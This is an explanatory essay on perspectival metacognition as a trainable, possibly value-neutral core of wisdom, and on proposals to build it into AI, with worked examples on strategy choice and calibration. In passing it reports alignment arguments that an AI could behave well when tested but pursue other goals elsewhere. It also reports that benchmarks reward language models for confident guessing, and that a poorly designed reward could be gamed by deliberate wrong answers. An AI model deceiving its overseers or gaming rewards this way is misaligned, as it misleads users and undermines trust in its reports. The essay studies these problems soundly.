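# Perspectival metacognition as a trainable, value-neutral core of wisdom

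## What perspectival metacognition is and what is claimed for it

Perspectival metacognition is a group of thinking skills for handling several points of view on a situation, including one's own. They include recognising the limits of one's knowledge, seeing a problem from other people's positions, noticing which features of a situation call for a different approach, and balancing the interests at stake. Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, and several colleagues hold that these skills form the core of wisdom. Since 2024 some of them have also proposed building the skills into artificial intelligence (AI).

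Part of the appeal is practical. People disagree about what is worth pursuing, and they have no agreed procedure for settling such disagreements. If wisdom is mostly a matter of how one thinks, teachers and engineers might train it much as they train arithmetic or chess, without first deciding whose values are right. This assumes that learners get enough correction to arrive at the same competence, and that the competence does not change their ends (what they ultimately pursue, as opposed to the means they use).

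### How wisdom came to mean metacognition

Metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. For example, a student monitors her thinking when she notices that she hasn't understood a chapter, and controls it when she rereads the chapter for that reason. Wisdom researchers adopted the idea gradually, and dropped other elements from their definition of wisdom as they did.

The first comprehensive programme of wisdom research grew up around the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. Psychologists there developed the Berlin model, which defines wisdom as expert knowledge about the important and difficult issues of human life, as Glück and Weststrate (2022) explain in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*. A wise person knows a good deal about life and how to deal with it, and also keeps in mind that people's values and circumstances differ and that the future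 is uncertain. Only that awareness of difference and uncertainty looks like metacognition. Robert Sternberg's balance theory of 1998 added a moral aim. Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (2021), in *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking*, describe wisdom in this theory as a skill in applying tacit knowledge, guided by values, to achieve a common good.

Grossmann's research moved attention from what people know to how they think about a concrete problem, which Grossmann calls wise reasoning. In *Wisdom is a social-ecological rather than person-centric phenomenon*, Grossmann, Dorfman and Oakes (2020) list its parts as intellectual humility, open-mindedness, attention to broader perspectives and possible changes, and integration of diverse viewpoints. They point out that people tend to reason more wisely about social problems than personal ones, although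 they know more about the personal ones. That is a good reason to separate wise reasoning from the stock of life knowledge in the Berlin model.

In 2019 Grossmann and other researchers met to look for common ground, and in 2020 they published the common wisdom model. They briefly defined wisdom as the "morally-grounded application of meta-cognition to reasoning and problem-solving". *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom* (Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues, 2020) names two components, perspectival metacognition and moral aspirations. A University of Waterloo announcement lists the metacognitive elements as humility about one's own knowledge, adapting to contexts, engaging multiple viewpoints and attempting to balance them. Passages from the original paper on the Journal Entries podcast page, *The Science of Wisdom by Igor Grossmann*, list the moral elements as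 a balance of self- and other-oriented interests, the pursuit of truth, and an orientation toward shared humanity. Both lists include balance, so the two components overlapped from the start. Because neither includes emotion, Glück (2020), in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life*, considers the model a convincing account of wise reasoning but an incomplete one of wise behaviour.

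Researchers accepted the metacognitive half of the common model more readily than the moral half. In a survey of scholars of wisdom, morality and culture, Grossmann (2021, *2021 International Wisdom Summit Survey*) found that almost half of 135 respondents thought morality necessary for wisdom. Yet the 43 respondents who knew the common model most often mentioned agreeing with its metacognitive half. They disagreed about the moral half, with some wanting more detail and others calling morality irrelevant to wisdom. The sample was small and English-speaking, and Grossmann warns against reading it as a census of the field.

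Johnson, Karimi and colleagues then applied the metacognitive half of the definition to AI without the moral half. *Imagining and building wise machines* (first preprint November 2024, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026) defines wisdom as a suite of abilities for solving intractable problems, with no moral component. Its eleven authors include Grossmann and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. In a box on the history of the field, they acknowledge that metacognition is central to wisdom but "does not exhaust it", since most models also treat concern for others and the common good as central. As a possible explanation, they add that serving the common good may be the most effective policy, even for a self-interested person, when people deal with the same partners repeatedly or have a reputation to keep. This treats serving the common good as a prediction about how capable agents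 will behave rather than as part of the definition of wisdom.

*Navigating the Unknown* (Grossmann and Weststrate, 2026), an article for the *Annual Review of Psychology*, describes perspectival metacognition as the capacity to recognise epistemic limits, coordinate viewpoints, and track uncertainty and change. This capacity regulates how people select and use folk theories of wisdom, such as proverbs and admired examples. The article also reports evidence connecting wisdom-related processes with cooperation and relational well-being. Its short description does not name balancing interests, the skill nearest to morality.

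### The skills and the problems they are for

Johnson and colleagues divide wisdom into two layers. Object-level strategies produce candidate solutions through rules of thumb ("avoid the worst case"), stories about how events will unfold, or formal calculations. People use metacognitive strategies to manage the object-level ones by getting the necessary inputs, choosing between conflicting recommendations and checking the results. The paper names six metacognitive skills. The examples below are adapted from its cases.

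| Skill | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Awareness of what one does and does not know | A cardiologist realises that she does not understand a patient's symptoms |
| Perspective seeking | Drawing on several perspectives | She consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history |
| Context sensitivity ("context adaptability" in the paper) | Noticing what makes a situation like or unlike others | She considers whether something unusual about the patient limits the relevance of the colleague's expertise |
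| Epistemic deference | Willingness to defer to other people's expertise | She adopts the colleague's view |
| Scenario flexibility | Considering the different ways in which a situation could unfold | A political consultant imagines that the candidate has lost and works out why |
| Viewpoint balancing | Recognising discrepant interests and integrating them into one decision | A mother whose children are quarrelling about money checks that a compromise would not let one exploit the other |

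A problem can be intractable, in the paper's sense, because its goals are unclear, as when two values have no common scale or the choice will change what the person wants. The probabilities may also be unavailable, because nobody can list the possible outcomes, small initial differences have large effects, the underlying process keeps changing, or the case lies far outside past experience. Or the best answer may exist but take more computation to find than anyone can carry out.

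This is why the authors separate perspectival metacognition from the ordinary kind. Ordinary metacognition, such as monitoring one's memory or checking a chain of reasoning, improves performance on well-structured tasks with clear criteria of accuracy, such as arithmetic. Perspectival metacognition is for ill-structured, value-laden social problems, in which people must coordinate partly incompatible standpoints and cannot just mark each one right or wrong. Its aim is to see the situation as clearly as possible rather than to find the single correct answer.

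Some of this may not be metacognition. In their 2020 paper, Grossmann and his co-authors imagined a person who must catch a train to deliver the rings for a friend's wedding and can get a ticket only by stealing one. An unwise person applies the rule that stealing is wrong, while a wiser one also considers loyalty to the friend. Lees and Young (2020), in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, object that this is just weighing alternatives, as someone does when hesitating between tasty and healthy food, and need not involve thinking about thought. The objection has force, and it also bears on neutrality, because anyone who calls the second traveller wiser has already decided that loyalty deserves some weight.

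### What the skills would do for AI

Johnson and colleagues attribute several weaknesses of current AI systems to a lack of perspectival metacognition. They argue that a system with this ability would be more robust, because it would lower its confidence in unfamiliar situations and reject implausible results. It would be easier to understand, since justifying a decision requires knowing something about how one reached it. It would cooperate better, because it would have more information about what its partners can do, and it would be safer, because it could predict its own failures.

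Johnson and colleagues make their boldest claim about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their users intend. Their 2024 preprint presented wise AI as "an alternative to aligning AI with specific human values". The 2026 version is more cautious and recommends engineering wise social interaction in addition to alignment, or perhaps in place of it. The reasons are much the same as those for favoring a value-neutral core in general. People disagree about which goals AI should serve, moral views have changed greatly even in recent history, and a system built around today's values might keep them from changing further. Johnson and colleagues would therefore align AI with the right strategies rather than the "right" values, and leave values to develop through institutions and continued reflection.

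One proposed strategy is a bias toward inaction, in which the system refrains from an action if the action risks harm by the standard of any one of several conflicting human norms. This is a sensible precaution but hardly a neutral one, because somebody has to choose the norms and the rule favours people who benefit from inaction.

### The argument that capabilities converge

An argument from the literature on AI risk shows why much depends on whether these skills belong with abilities like arithmetic or with values. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, starts from the observation that some questions have something like a single answer, such as what the environment is like, how to find out, and which actions change it in which ways. A learner with a false belief makes false predictions, which expose the error. A learner with a faulty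 method of forming beliefs also predicts badly, and training that penalises bad predictions will tend to repair the method. Learners that start in different places therefore end up with similar abilities.

The choice of what to pursue has no such check. Two agents can share every belief about the world and still want different things, without either making a false prediction as a result. Yudkowsky writes that ends have "unbounded degrees of freedom" and that an agent could settle on any of several sets of ends and endorse them on reflection. A system may also behave as its trainers want in every case they test but pursue something else in other cases, and, as Yudkowsky puts it, reality does not "hit back" at that discrepancy.

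Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, makes the same point with a metaphor. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, so different systems converge on good capabilities, which Soares calls an "attractor well". A simple logical structure underlies these lessons, as the laws of arithmetic underlie many separate facts about dividing apples. But what the system optimises for is a free parameter, and nothing pulls it as strongly toward what people want. Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities begin to work far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not.

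Both authors rely heavily on one historical case. Natural selection favoured reproduction in the ancestors of humans, yet the general intelligence that emerged produced both Moon landings and contraception. One case is thin support for a forecast, and a later review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, also presents the opposite view, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. Part of the disagreement depends on how much people continue to supervise the system. The narrower premise withstands most of that dispute. Training can change what a system pursues, but that correction depends on the trainers' judgement, whereas a false belief about the weather can be corrected by observing the weather.

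Neither essay is about wisdom, but the argument, applied to perspectival metacognition, makes it hard to claim both safety and neutrality for it. If the skills are like arithmetic, different learners can converge on them, and a school or laboratory can train them without choosing between values, but a person or machine with bad goals will just pursue those goals more competently. If the skills instead come with concern for others, they offer some protection, but the argument no longer gives any reason to expect learners to converge on them unaided.

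The fact that humans share these skills does not settle which supposition is right. Johnson and colleagues suspect that metacognitive abilities are mainly evolutionary adaptations, while people acquire most object-level strategies through experience and teaching. They offer this only as a starting point. If it is correct, people may have similar metacognitive skills because they share a biology, and an AI system with a different history would not necessarily develop the same ones. Johnson and colleagues think experience alone is unlikely to be enough.

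### When feedback teaches

Convergence requires feedback, and research on expertise gives fairly specific conditions under which feedback works. Daniel Kahneman studied biased judgement and Gary Klein studied skilled professionals, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agreed that the likely quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the person has had an opportunity to learn its regularities. Medicine and firefighting are fairly predictable environments. The future prices of individual shares and long-range political events are close to unpredictable, so long experience with them does little to improve intuition. People can still learn when outcomes depend partly on chance. A good poker player loses many hands, but good play reliably raises the odds of winning, and its effect becomes visible over enough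 hands.

The feedback also has to be immediate and accurate, according to Larrick and Feiler in *Expertise in Decision Making*. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) summarises the work of the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who calls a domain "kind" if it provides accurate and reliable feedback and "wicked" if feedback is absent or biased. Meteorology is kind because forecasters soon learn whether they were right. Recruiters and admissions officers, by contrast, seldom see how their choices perform, and judges get no rapid feedback on parole decisions, as the course notes *Expertise* point out. When judges refuse parole, they never find out what the prisoner would have done if released.

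For perspectival metacognition, feedback must also not depend on the values of whoever does the scoring, a condition that work on expertise can usually take for granted. Outcome feedback, meaning correction by what later happens, meets this condition. An overconfident forecaster can be corrected by checking how often it rained, whatever anyone thinks of rain. Rater feedback, in which a person or a model judges the reasoning or the answer, may not meet it. Raters can be prompt, consistent and in complete agreement because they share a standard that other people would reject. They also make systematic mistakes, and Yudkowsky warns that a system trained on their verdicts learns those mistakes too. Learners who train under the same raters may come to resemble one another, but this alone does not show that outcomes have corrected them.

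These conditions look discouraging for perspectival metacognition, which is meant for problems with unclear goals, changing circumstances and no clear criterion of accuracy, roughly where feedback is worst. Glück remarks that recognising a wise solution to a truly complex problem seems to take a good deal of wisdom itself. Still, people can train a skill on easier problems than the ones where they most need it. We can often check, question by question, whether someone knows as much as they think they do, even if we cannot check whether a divorce was wise. We can also check a guess about what another person believes, if we can ask that person and they answer honestly. It is harder to check a judgement about how to weigh two people's interests against each other, because even complete knowledge of the consequences would not settle how much each person's interests should count.

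### Three senses of "value-neutral"

The word "neutral" can refer to how observers score a skill, the ends it can serve, or how learning it affects the learner. A skill can be neutral in some of these senses but not others. For example, an examiner can mark a medical diagnosis without sharing the patient's values, and a poisoner could use the same knowledge, but years on the wards may change what a student cares about.

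Scoring is neutral if observers with different values would give the same mark based on the same evidence. Scoring a forecast easily meets this standard. For viewpoint balancing, neutrality depends on what is scored. Whether a person mentioned both sides of a dispute is close to a factual question, but judging how well the person balanced them requires a view about which interests count and how much. Both can be called viewpoint balancing, and a high score for mentioning both sides is no evidence of balancing them well.

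A skill is neutral in use if it can serve any ends. Lees and Young note that the common wisdom model at first presents its two halves as independent, which would allow for people with strong metacognition and weak moral aspirations. They compare such people to Machiavellian manipulators. Johnson and colleagues leave the matter open for machines. Their outstanding questions include whether someone could subvert wise AI to malicious ends and whether greater wisdom would counter the problem or make it worse. A skill can fail this test and still pass the one on scoring, since raters might agree perfectly on how to measure a skill that nobody could exercise while indifferent to other people.

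Neutrality in acquisition means that a learner who gains the skill keeps the ends they had before. The sources are inconsistent on this point. Lees and Young found that the 2020 paper sometimes described moral aspirations as the motive for perspectival metacognition, and elsewhere described metacognition as able to override the impulse to protect one's own interests. *Cultivating wisdom through metacognition* (Grossmann and Johnson, 2025) defines metacognition as the ability to reflect on and regulate one's thoughts, goals and emotions, and a person who regulates their goals may well end up with different ones.

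Johnson and colleagues report that people with wise metacognition are more oriented toward the common good, and suggest that wise AI might be too. This association has several possible explanations. The skills may produce concern for the common good, the concern may motivate people to use the skills, or the same upbringing may produce both. Capable reasoners may also act out of self-interest, because they see the advantages of cooperating with partners who can retaliate. In that case their behavior would improve but their goals would not change, and the improvement would last only as long as their partners could punish them.

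## Choosing a strategy that fits the situation

Researchers have a fairly exact theory of how an agent should fit its way of thinking to the problem at hand. It includes a formula for choosing between strategies, and psychologists have tested how people learn to make such choices. This part of perspectival metacognition therefore plausibly resembles arithmetic, but anyone using the formula must first make value judgments about how much a good result matters and how heavily to weigh the time and effort it takes.

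### Why some problems resist calculation

Johnson and colleagues remark that people living in a textbook would not need wisdom, because every problem would have a correct answer and they would have the information to find it. Many real problems are intractable. The table lists Johnson and colleagues' terms for the different kinds of intractable problem, with examples from an imaginary heart clinic.

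| Type of problem | What is missing | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | A common scale for the values in conflict | A patient must choose between a longer life and one in which he can still climb mountains |
| Transformative | Preferences that stay the same whatever happens | A transplant may change what the patient cares about |
| Radically uncertain | A list of the possible outcomes | Nobody can list everything a new implant might do over thirty years |
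| Chaotic | Tolerance for small errors about the starting point | A slight difference in the state of the heart decides whether a dangerous rhythm sets in |
| Nonstationary | A process that stays the same over time | An infection becomes resistant to the usual drug |
| Out of distribution | Similar past cases | The symptoms match nothing the cardiologist has seen |
| Computationally explosive | Enough time or computing power | There are too many combinations of drugs and doses to compare |

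These difficulties need different remedies. A faster computer helps with the drug combinations, and more experience helps with unusual symptoms, but neither provides a common scale for comparing longevity with mountaineering.

### How the control process works

People facing such problems usually have several object-level strategies available. Many are heuristics, rules of thumb that use only a few pieces of information. Heuristics save effort and can be more accurate than a full analysis, which may overfit, treating accidental details of past cases as general patterns. But people have too many strategies, and they conflict, as the proverbs "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" do. The cardiologist in Johnson and colleagues' example can use a risk-scoring algorithm, trust her own judgement, or follow the rule of trusting knowledgeable experts.

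Johnson and colleagues describe three processes for managing these strategies. *Input seeking* obtains the information that a strategy needs, as when the cardiologist consults her junior colleague. *Conflict resolution* selects a strategy when several give different answers, as when she adopts her colleague's judgement over her own. *Outcome monitoring* then checks whether the result is plausible. For example, she might notice that his diagnosis implies an abnormal blood test when the test was normal, and reopen the question.

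Johnson and colleagues illustrate outcome monitoring with a mother who checks that a compromise would not let one child exploit the other. They present this as a safeguard against nonsensical outcomes, but a diagnosis that conflicts with a blood test is probably false, whereas an exploitative compromise may be workable and the mother rejects it because it is unfair. So at least one of the three processes, outcome monitoring, can depend on values even when it looks like a check for errors.

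The account also leaves open how to do each job well, including how unfamiliar a case must be before the cardiologist should consult someone and how much delay would be too much. The formal theory of strategy choice deals with such questions.

### The formula

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald laid the foundations of this theory, rational metareasoning, in 1991, treating thinking as an activity with benefits and costs. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that they defined the value of a computation as how much an agent can expect its decision to improve if it performs the computation and then continues optimally, minus the cost of the computations. When no further computation has positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

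Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, apply the idea to complete strategies. The value of using strategy *s* on problem *p* is

VOC(*s*, *p*) = E[U(*s*(*p*); *p*) − cost(*s*, *p*)]

VOC stands for "value of computation". The term *s*(*p*) is the action the strategy leads to, and U is the utility of that action, meaning how good the agent considers it. E is the expected value, the average over possible results weighted by their probabilities. Lieder and Griffiths assume that the cost is mainly time, so they multiply the time a strategy takes by what the agent could otherwise gain per unit of time. The agent should choose the strategy with the highest VOC.

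For problems with only one kind of success, a rule that the psychologist John Anderson proposed in 1990 is easier to calculate. It multiplies the probability of success by the value of success and subtracts the cost.

### A doctor who can consult a colleague

Suppose a correct diagnosis scores 100 points and a wrong one scores 0. A doctor's own judgement is right in 70% of familiar cases and 40% of unfamiliar ones. If she consults a colleague, the diagnosis is right 65% of the time in both kinds of case, but consulting takes 5 points off her score. Her own judgement therefore averages 70 points in familiar cases and 40 in unfamiliar ones, while consulting averages 65 − 5 = 60 in both. She should rely on herself in familiar cases and consult in unfamiliar ones. If the two kinds of case are equally common, her average scores are as follows.

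| Policy | Average when consulting costs 5 | Average when consulting costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Always use own judgement | 55 | 55 |
| Always consult | 60 | 35 |
| Consult only in unfamiliar cases | 65 | 52.5 |

The gain from adapting depends on how well she can tell the cases apart. If she correctly recognises a share *r* of each kind, her average at the lower cost is 50 + 15*r*. This is 65 if she recognises every case, but only 60 if she recognises two-thirds of them, which is the same as she would get by consulting every time. Below two-thirds, she does worse by adapting than by always consulting. People can measure this part of the skill whatever their values, by checking whether her own judgement fails more often in the cases she marks as unfamiliar.

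Another doctor might value speed so highly that she deducts 30 points for a consultation. In an unfamiliar case, consulting is then worth 65 − 30 = 35 points to her, less than the 40 she can expect from her own judgement, so she never consults. She knows the same facts as the first doctor, uses the same procedure and makes no mistake in applying it. The choice changes when the deduction exceeds 25 points, the value of the extra accuracy.

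If the second doctor has a fault, it lies in her priorities rather than in her ability to choose a strategy. An observer might reasonably call her arrogant or careless. The procedure is neutral in use because it serves both doctors equally well, but a rater who gives marks for how often people consult would score the second doctor lower and so favour the first doctor's priorities.

The resources that thinking requires also affect whether humans and machines would acquire the same habits. Johnson and colleagues note that human metacognition largely serves to save scarce mental resources, and that an AI system with more computing power might rationally put in far more effort. But computing uses resources too, and simple rules help any agent that lacks complete information. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) already applies the formula to the amount of reasoning a language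 model does. Two agents could follow the formula perfectly and still differ in how often they stop to check, because thinking takes fewer resources for one of them.

### Learning which strategy works

The formula describes the best choice but not a practical way of making it. As *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes, Russell and Wefald themselves recognised that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable. Some later systems therefore consider only the immediate benefit of the next computation. People have a similar problem. According to Lieder and Griffiths, fully weighing the pros and cons of each strategy would usually take longer than using the most accurate one, and someone who had to decide how to decide might never finish.

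One way around this is to learn from results. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto proposed a theory of strategy selection learning in 2006, and *The importance of learning when making inferences* (Rieskamp, 2008) sets out its equations. Each strategy has a score, and the probability of choosing a strategy equals its share of the total. After each decision, the learner adds the payoff to the score of the strategy that produced it. For example, if two strategies have scores of 60 and 40, the learner has a 40% chance of choosing the lower-scoring one. If that strategy then earns 20 points, both scores are 60 and the learner is equally likely to choose either. The starting scores reflect experience with similar decisions, and the higher they are, the longer new payoffs take to change the learner's preference.

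*When to use which heuristic* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2015) summarises an experiment in which Rieskamp and Otto tested the theory by having two groups make 168 choices between investments, with feedback. In one group's environment, the better strategy was a rule called Take The Best, which decides by the most reliable attribute on which the options differ and ignores the rest. In the other group's environment, it was better to weigh all the attributes together. Over time, the payoffs moved each group's choices toward the strategy that worked in its own environment, which is convergence on a small scale.

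People can also learn from payoffs what they could have worked out with a short calculation. Rieskamp reanalysed a 2003 experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks, in which participants predicted which company's shares would be more profitable. A correct answer earned 7 pence, and each of six pieces of information cost 1 penny. Anyone who bought all six could earn at most 1 penny, while guessing at random earned 3.5 pence on average. Yet at first, a strategy of weighing many pieces of information described participants' choices better than the more frugal Take The Best. Take The Best described them better only after many rounds of feedback. Rieskamp cautions that researchers can't observe a strategy directly. They infer it from what people look up and choose, and a different model might explain the same behaviour.

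This kind of learning requires situations that recur in much the same form. In an experiment by Bröder and Schiffer (2006), the best strategy changed for half the participants after 80 decisions. Some had learned to rely on single attributes and now needed to weigh several. Rieskamp classified only 27% of them as using the better strategy in the second half, compared with 65% of those who had to switch in the opposite direction. In Rieskamp's simulation of the harder switch, the better strategy became the more likely choice only after about 100 further decisions, although real participants adapted somewhat faster. People are slow to switch partly because they seldom see how well the alternative performs while they stick to the old strategy. For example, a cardiologist who never consults anyone gets no evidence about what consulting would achieve.

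The learner must also see noticeably different results from different strategies. If a worse strategy gives almost as good a result as a better one, their scores stay close however many decisions the learner makes.

Keeping one score per strategy is too crude for the diagnosis example. A doctor who learned only average payoffs would at best settle on always consulting, for 60 points, and would never discover the mixed policy that earns 65. In 2015, Lieder and Griffiths tested whether people can do better. They gave 120 participants 30 decisions about which of two companies should receive a loan. Take The Best and the weighing strategy disagreed every time, and each was right in half the cases, so using only one of them would give the right answer 50% of the time. The participants were right 64.6% of the time. They did not improve detectably over the 30 decisions, so they probably already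 had most of the skill. They might also have used a single, more complex strategy that suited both kinds of case.

Another experiment gives better evidence of learning. Lieder and Griffiths's model assumes that people learn to use visible features of a problem to predict how well each strategy will do and how long it will take. To test this, Lieder and Griffiths taught 100 people two methods of sorting a list of numbers. "Cocktail sort" is quick for lists that are short or nearly in order, while "merge sort" is better for long lists in nearly reverse order. After 11 practice lists, participants chose a method for each of 18 new ones, knowing that they would have to carry out one of their choices. They chose merge sort for about 82% of the long, nearly reversed lists, but for only 30% of the long lists that were nearly in order. Overall, 83% of participants matched the method to the list more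 often than not, compared with 70.5% in simulations of the model. Theories in which people learn only average payoffs did not predict this pattern.

The longest practice list had 32 numbers and the long test lists had between 49 and 64, so participants were applying what they had learned to longer lists than they had practised. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train wise strategy choice on manageable problems. But the length and order of a list are easy to see, and a sorting method that suits a reversed list of 32 numbers also suits one of 64. Someone deciding whether to end a marriage has no comparable guide to which earlier decisions were similar. *Cultivating wisdom through metacognition* makes the related point that shortcuts and habits often fail in ill-defined problems and transformative decisions.

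The experimenters also decided in advance what counted as success. Participants earned pence for correct predictions or had to spend their own time sorting, and the exchange rate between gains and losses stayed the same throughout. If the reward had changed from one decision to the next, the same learning process would have had no stable target.

### When there is no single payoff

Outside the laboratory, people often have to set that exchange rate themselves. Rieskamp names this as the first obstacle to turning cost-benefit analysis into a working model of strategy choice, because benefits such as money and accuracy, and costs such as time and mental effort, all have to go on one scale. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Walasek and Brown (2023) argue that there is no common currency such as utility, although they note that models of decision-making usually assume one.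 On their view, people can compare options only with reference to particular "covering values", which may reflect their goals or even their current state.

If they are right, an agent with conflicting goals has no single number to enter for U, but the formula can still rule out some choices. In the diagnosis example, consulting about a familiar case is slower and less accurate, so a doctor who cares about speed and accuracy should use her own judgement, however she weighs the two. In unfamiliar cases, consulting is slower but more accurate, so her choice depends on whether the extra accuracy is worth the delay. It is useful to narrow the disagreement to that question, but she cannot answer it with the formula.

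Ranking her goals would not be enough either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that two things can be comparable without a common unit of measurement, since one can correctly judge that something is better without being able to measure how much better. A ranking may be enough when the results are certain. But consulting only raises the chance of a correct diagnosis from 40% to 65%, and the doctor has to weigh that increase against a delay that is certain. She can know that a correct diagnosis matters more than a prompt one and still not know how much delay the increase justifies.

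Other kinds of intractability affect other parts of the formula. When nobody can list all the possible outcomes, the formula has no complete set to average over. When a decision will change what the person wants, the formula has no rule for choosing between their utilities before and after the decision.

Learning from payoffs does not resolve a conflict between goals. Suppose the doctor is patient on half her days, when consulting takes 5 points off her payoff, and hurried on the other half, when it takes off 30. In unfamiliar cases, consulting gives her a net 60 points on patient days and 35 on hurried ones. That averages 47.5, compared with 40 for her own judgement. If she learns from the average, she will come to consult on hurried days too, although by her priorities on those days it is a mistake. She could learn a separate habit for each kind of day, but she still could not learn from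 experience which priorities she ought to have.

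## Recognising the limits of one's knowledge

The doctor who could consult a colleague did best by relying on her own judgment in familiar cases and asking for help in unfamiliar ones, provided she could tell the two apart. Telling them apart takes intellectual humility, which gets the clearest feedback of the skills in perspectival metacognition. A doctor who says she is 90% sure of a diagnosis will often find out whether it was right, and after a hundred such diagnoses anyone can check whether about 90 were correct.

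But humility in ordinary speech also means being ready to say "I don't know". When to say it depends on how bad a mistake would be, so counting past diagnoses is not enough to decide.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, about 20% of the days when she forecasts 20%, and so on. A single forecast is very little evidence, because a day with a 70% chance of rain may stay dry, but a few hundred forecasts are usually enough to judge her calibration.

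To train a forecaster, a teacher needs a score that rewards her for saying what she believes. The simplest score deducts the distance between the forecast and what happened, so a forecast of 70% loses 0.3 points if it rains and 0.7 if it doesn't. Suppose the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%. If she says so, she loses 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 points on average. If she claims to be certain of rain, she loses only 0.30 on average, so this score would teach her to exaggerate.

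In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed a score that squares the distance. If she believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*, she loses (1 − *q*)² when it rains and *q*² when it does not. Her expected loss is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Both sides expand to *p* − 2*pq* + *q*². The term *p*(1 − *p*) comes from her uncertainty about the weather, and she cannot reduce it by changing her report. The term (*q* − *p*)² is the added penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *q* = *p*. With *p* = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest report and about 0.27 for a report of either 0.95 or 0.45, so understating her confidence is as bad for her score as overstating it by the same amount. Statisticians use the term "proper scoring rule" for a score that makes honest reports optimal.

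Good calibration alone is of little use. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people tell wet days from dry ones. Her average Brier loss is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A colleague who can identify half of the days as certain to be dry, and forecasts 60% for the rest, is also perfectly calibrated, but his average loss is only 0.12. The Brier score rewards telling cases apart as well as getting the overall level of confidence right. The doctor needs both abilities, because she can know that she misdiagnoses 45% of her patients without knowing when to consult.

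These corrections are based on the actual weather, so they are the same whatever a forecaster values. Two forecasters may still give different forecasts if one has better information, but the score rewards both for accurately reporting how much they know.

### When to answer and when to stay silent

People often have to decide whether to answer at all, rather than state their confidence as a percentage. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses this decision for language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text. These systems sometimes confidently state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucination.

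Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points and silence earns 0. Someone whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect to earn

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so *t* is the confidence threshold above which answering raises the expected score. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, the threshold is 0.5. A penalty of 3 points raises it to 0.75, and a penalty of 9 points raises it to 0.9.

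Ordinary right-or-wrong tests don't penalise wrong answers, so *t* is zero and any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than not answering. Of ten popular tests of language models that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question on a factual test and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Developers who choose between models by accuracy will tend to favour models that guess.

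The threshold reflects how bad an error is compared with the benefit of a right answer. In the 2026 paper's example, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than overstating how much weight a lift can carry. Someone at a pub quiz may as well guess. But if a wrong dose of a drug does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, a nurse's threshold should be 0.99. Medical evidence can show how many patients the wrong dose would injure and how seriously, but someone still has to decide how to weigh those injuries against the benefit to other patients.

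Giving silence a score of 0 is also a value judgement. In an emergency, silence may deserve a score of −0.5. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1, answering then has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 25%, compared with 50% when silence scores 0. So two nurses who score silence differently can agree on every probability and still disagree about when to speak, as the two doctors did about when to consult.

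Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. One model could then be the best at every threshold, because it could adjust to each. If the threshold is unstated, no single model can be best for everybody unless it is always right. Stating the threshold also helps make scoring neutral, because an examiner can test whether someone can meet a standard of caution without claiming that the standard is the right one.

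### Training calibration in language models

Researchers can control the feedback a language model gets much more closely than the feedback a person gets. A model first learns to predict the next word in existing text, and the usual score for those predictions is a proper scoring rule. Models at this stage therefore tend to assign fairly well-calibrated probabilities to words. Many developers then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of the outputs that earn rewards. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and models tend to become overconfident.

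Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward to score a model's stated confidence *q* as well as its answer. The model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss on its confidence. A confident right answer therefore earns almost 1 point, a confident wrong answer loses almost 1 point, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

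The reward needs both terms. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers and stating zero confidence in them. With both terms, an honest model whose answer has probability *p* of being right expects to score *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² points. This score increases with *p*, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and honestly reporting that probability.

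Not every proper scoring rule would work here. Damani and colleagues note that a logarithmic penalty, another standard choice, can make wrong answers attractive. Under that penalty, an honest answer with an even chance of being right would earn about 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19 points on average, less than the 0 points for a deliberate error.

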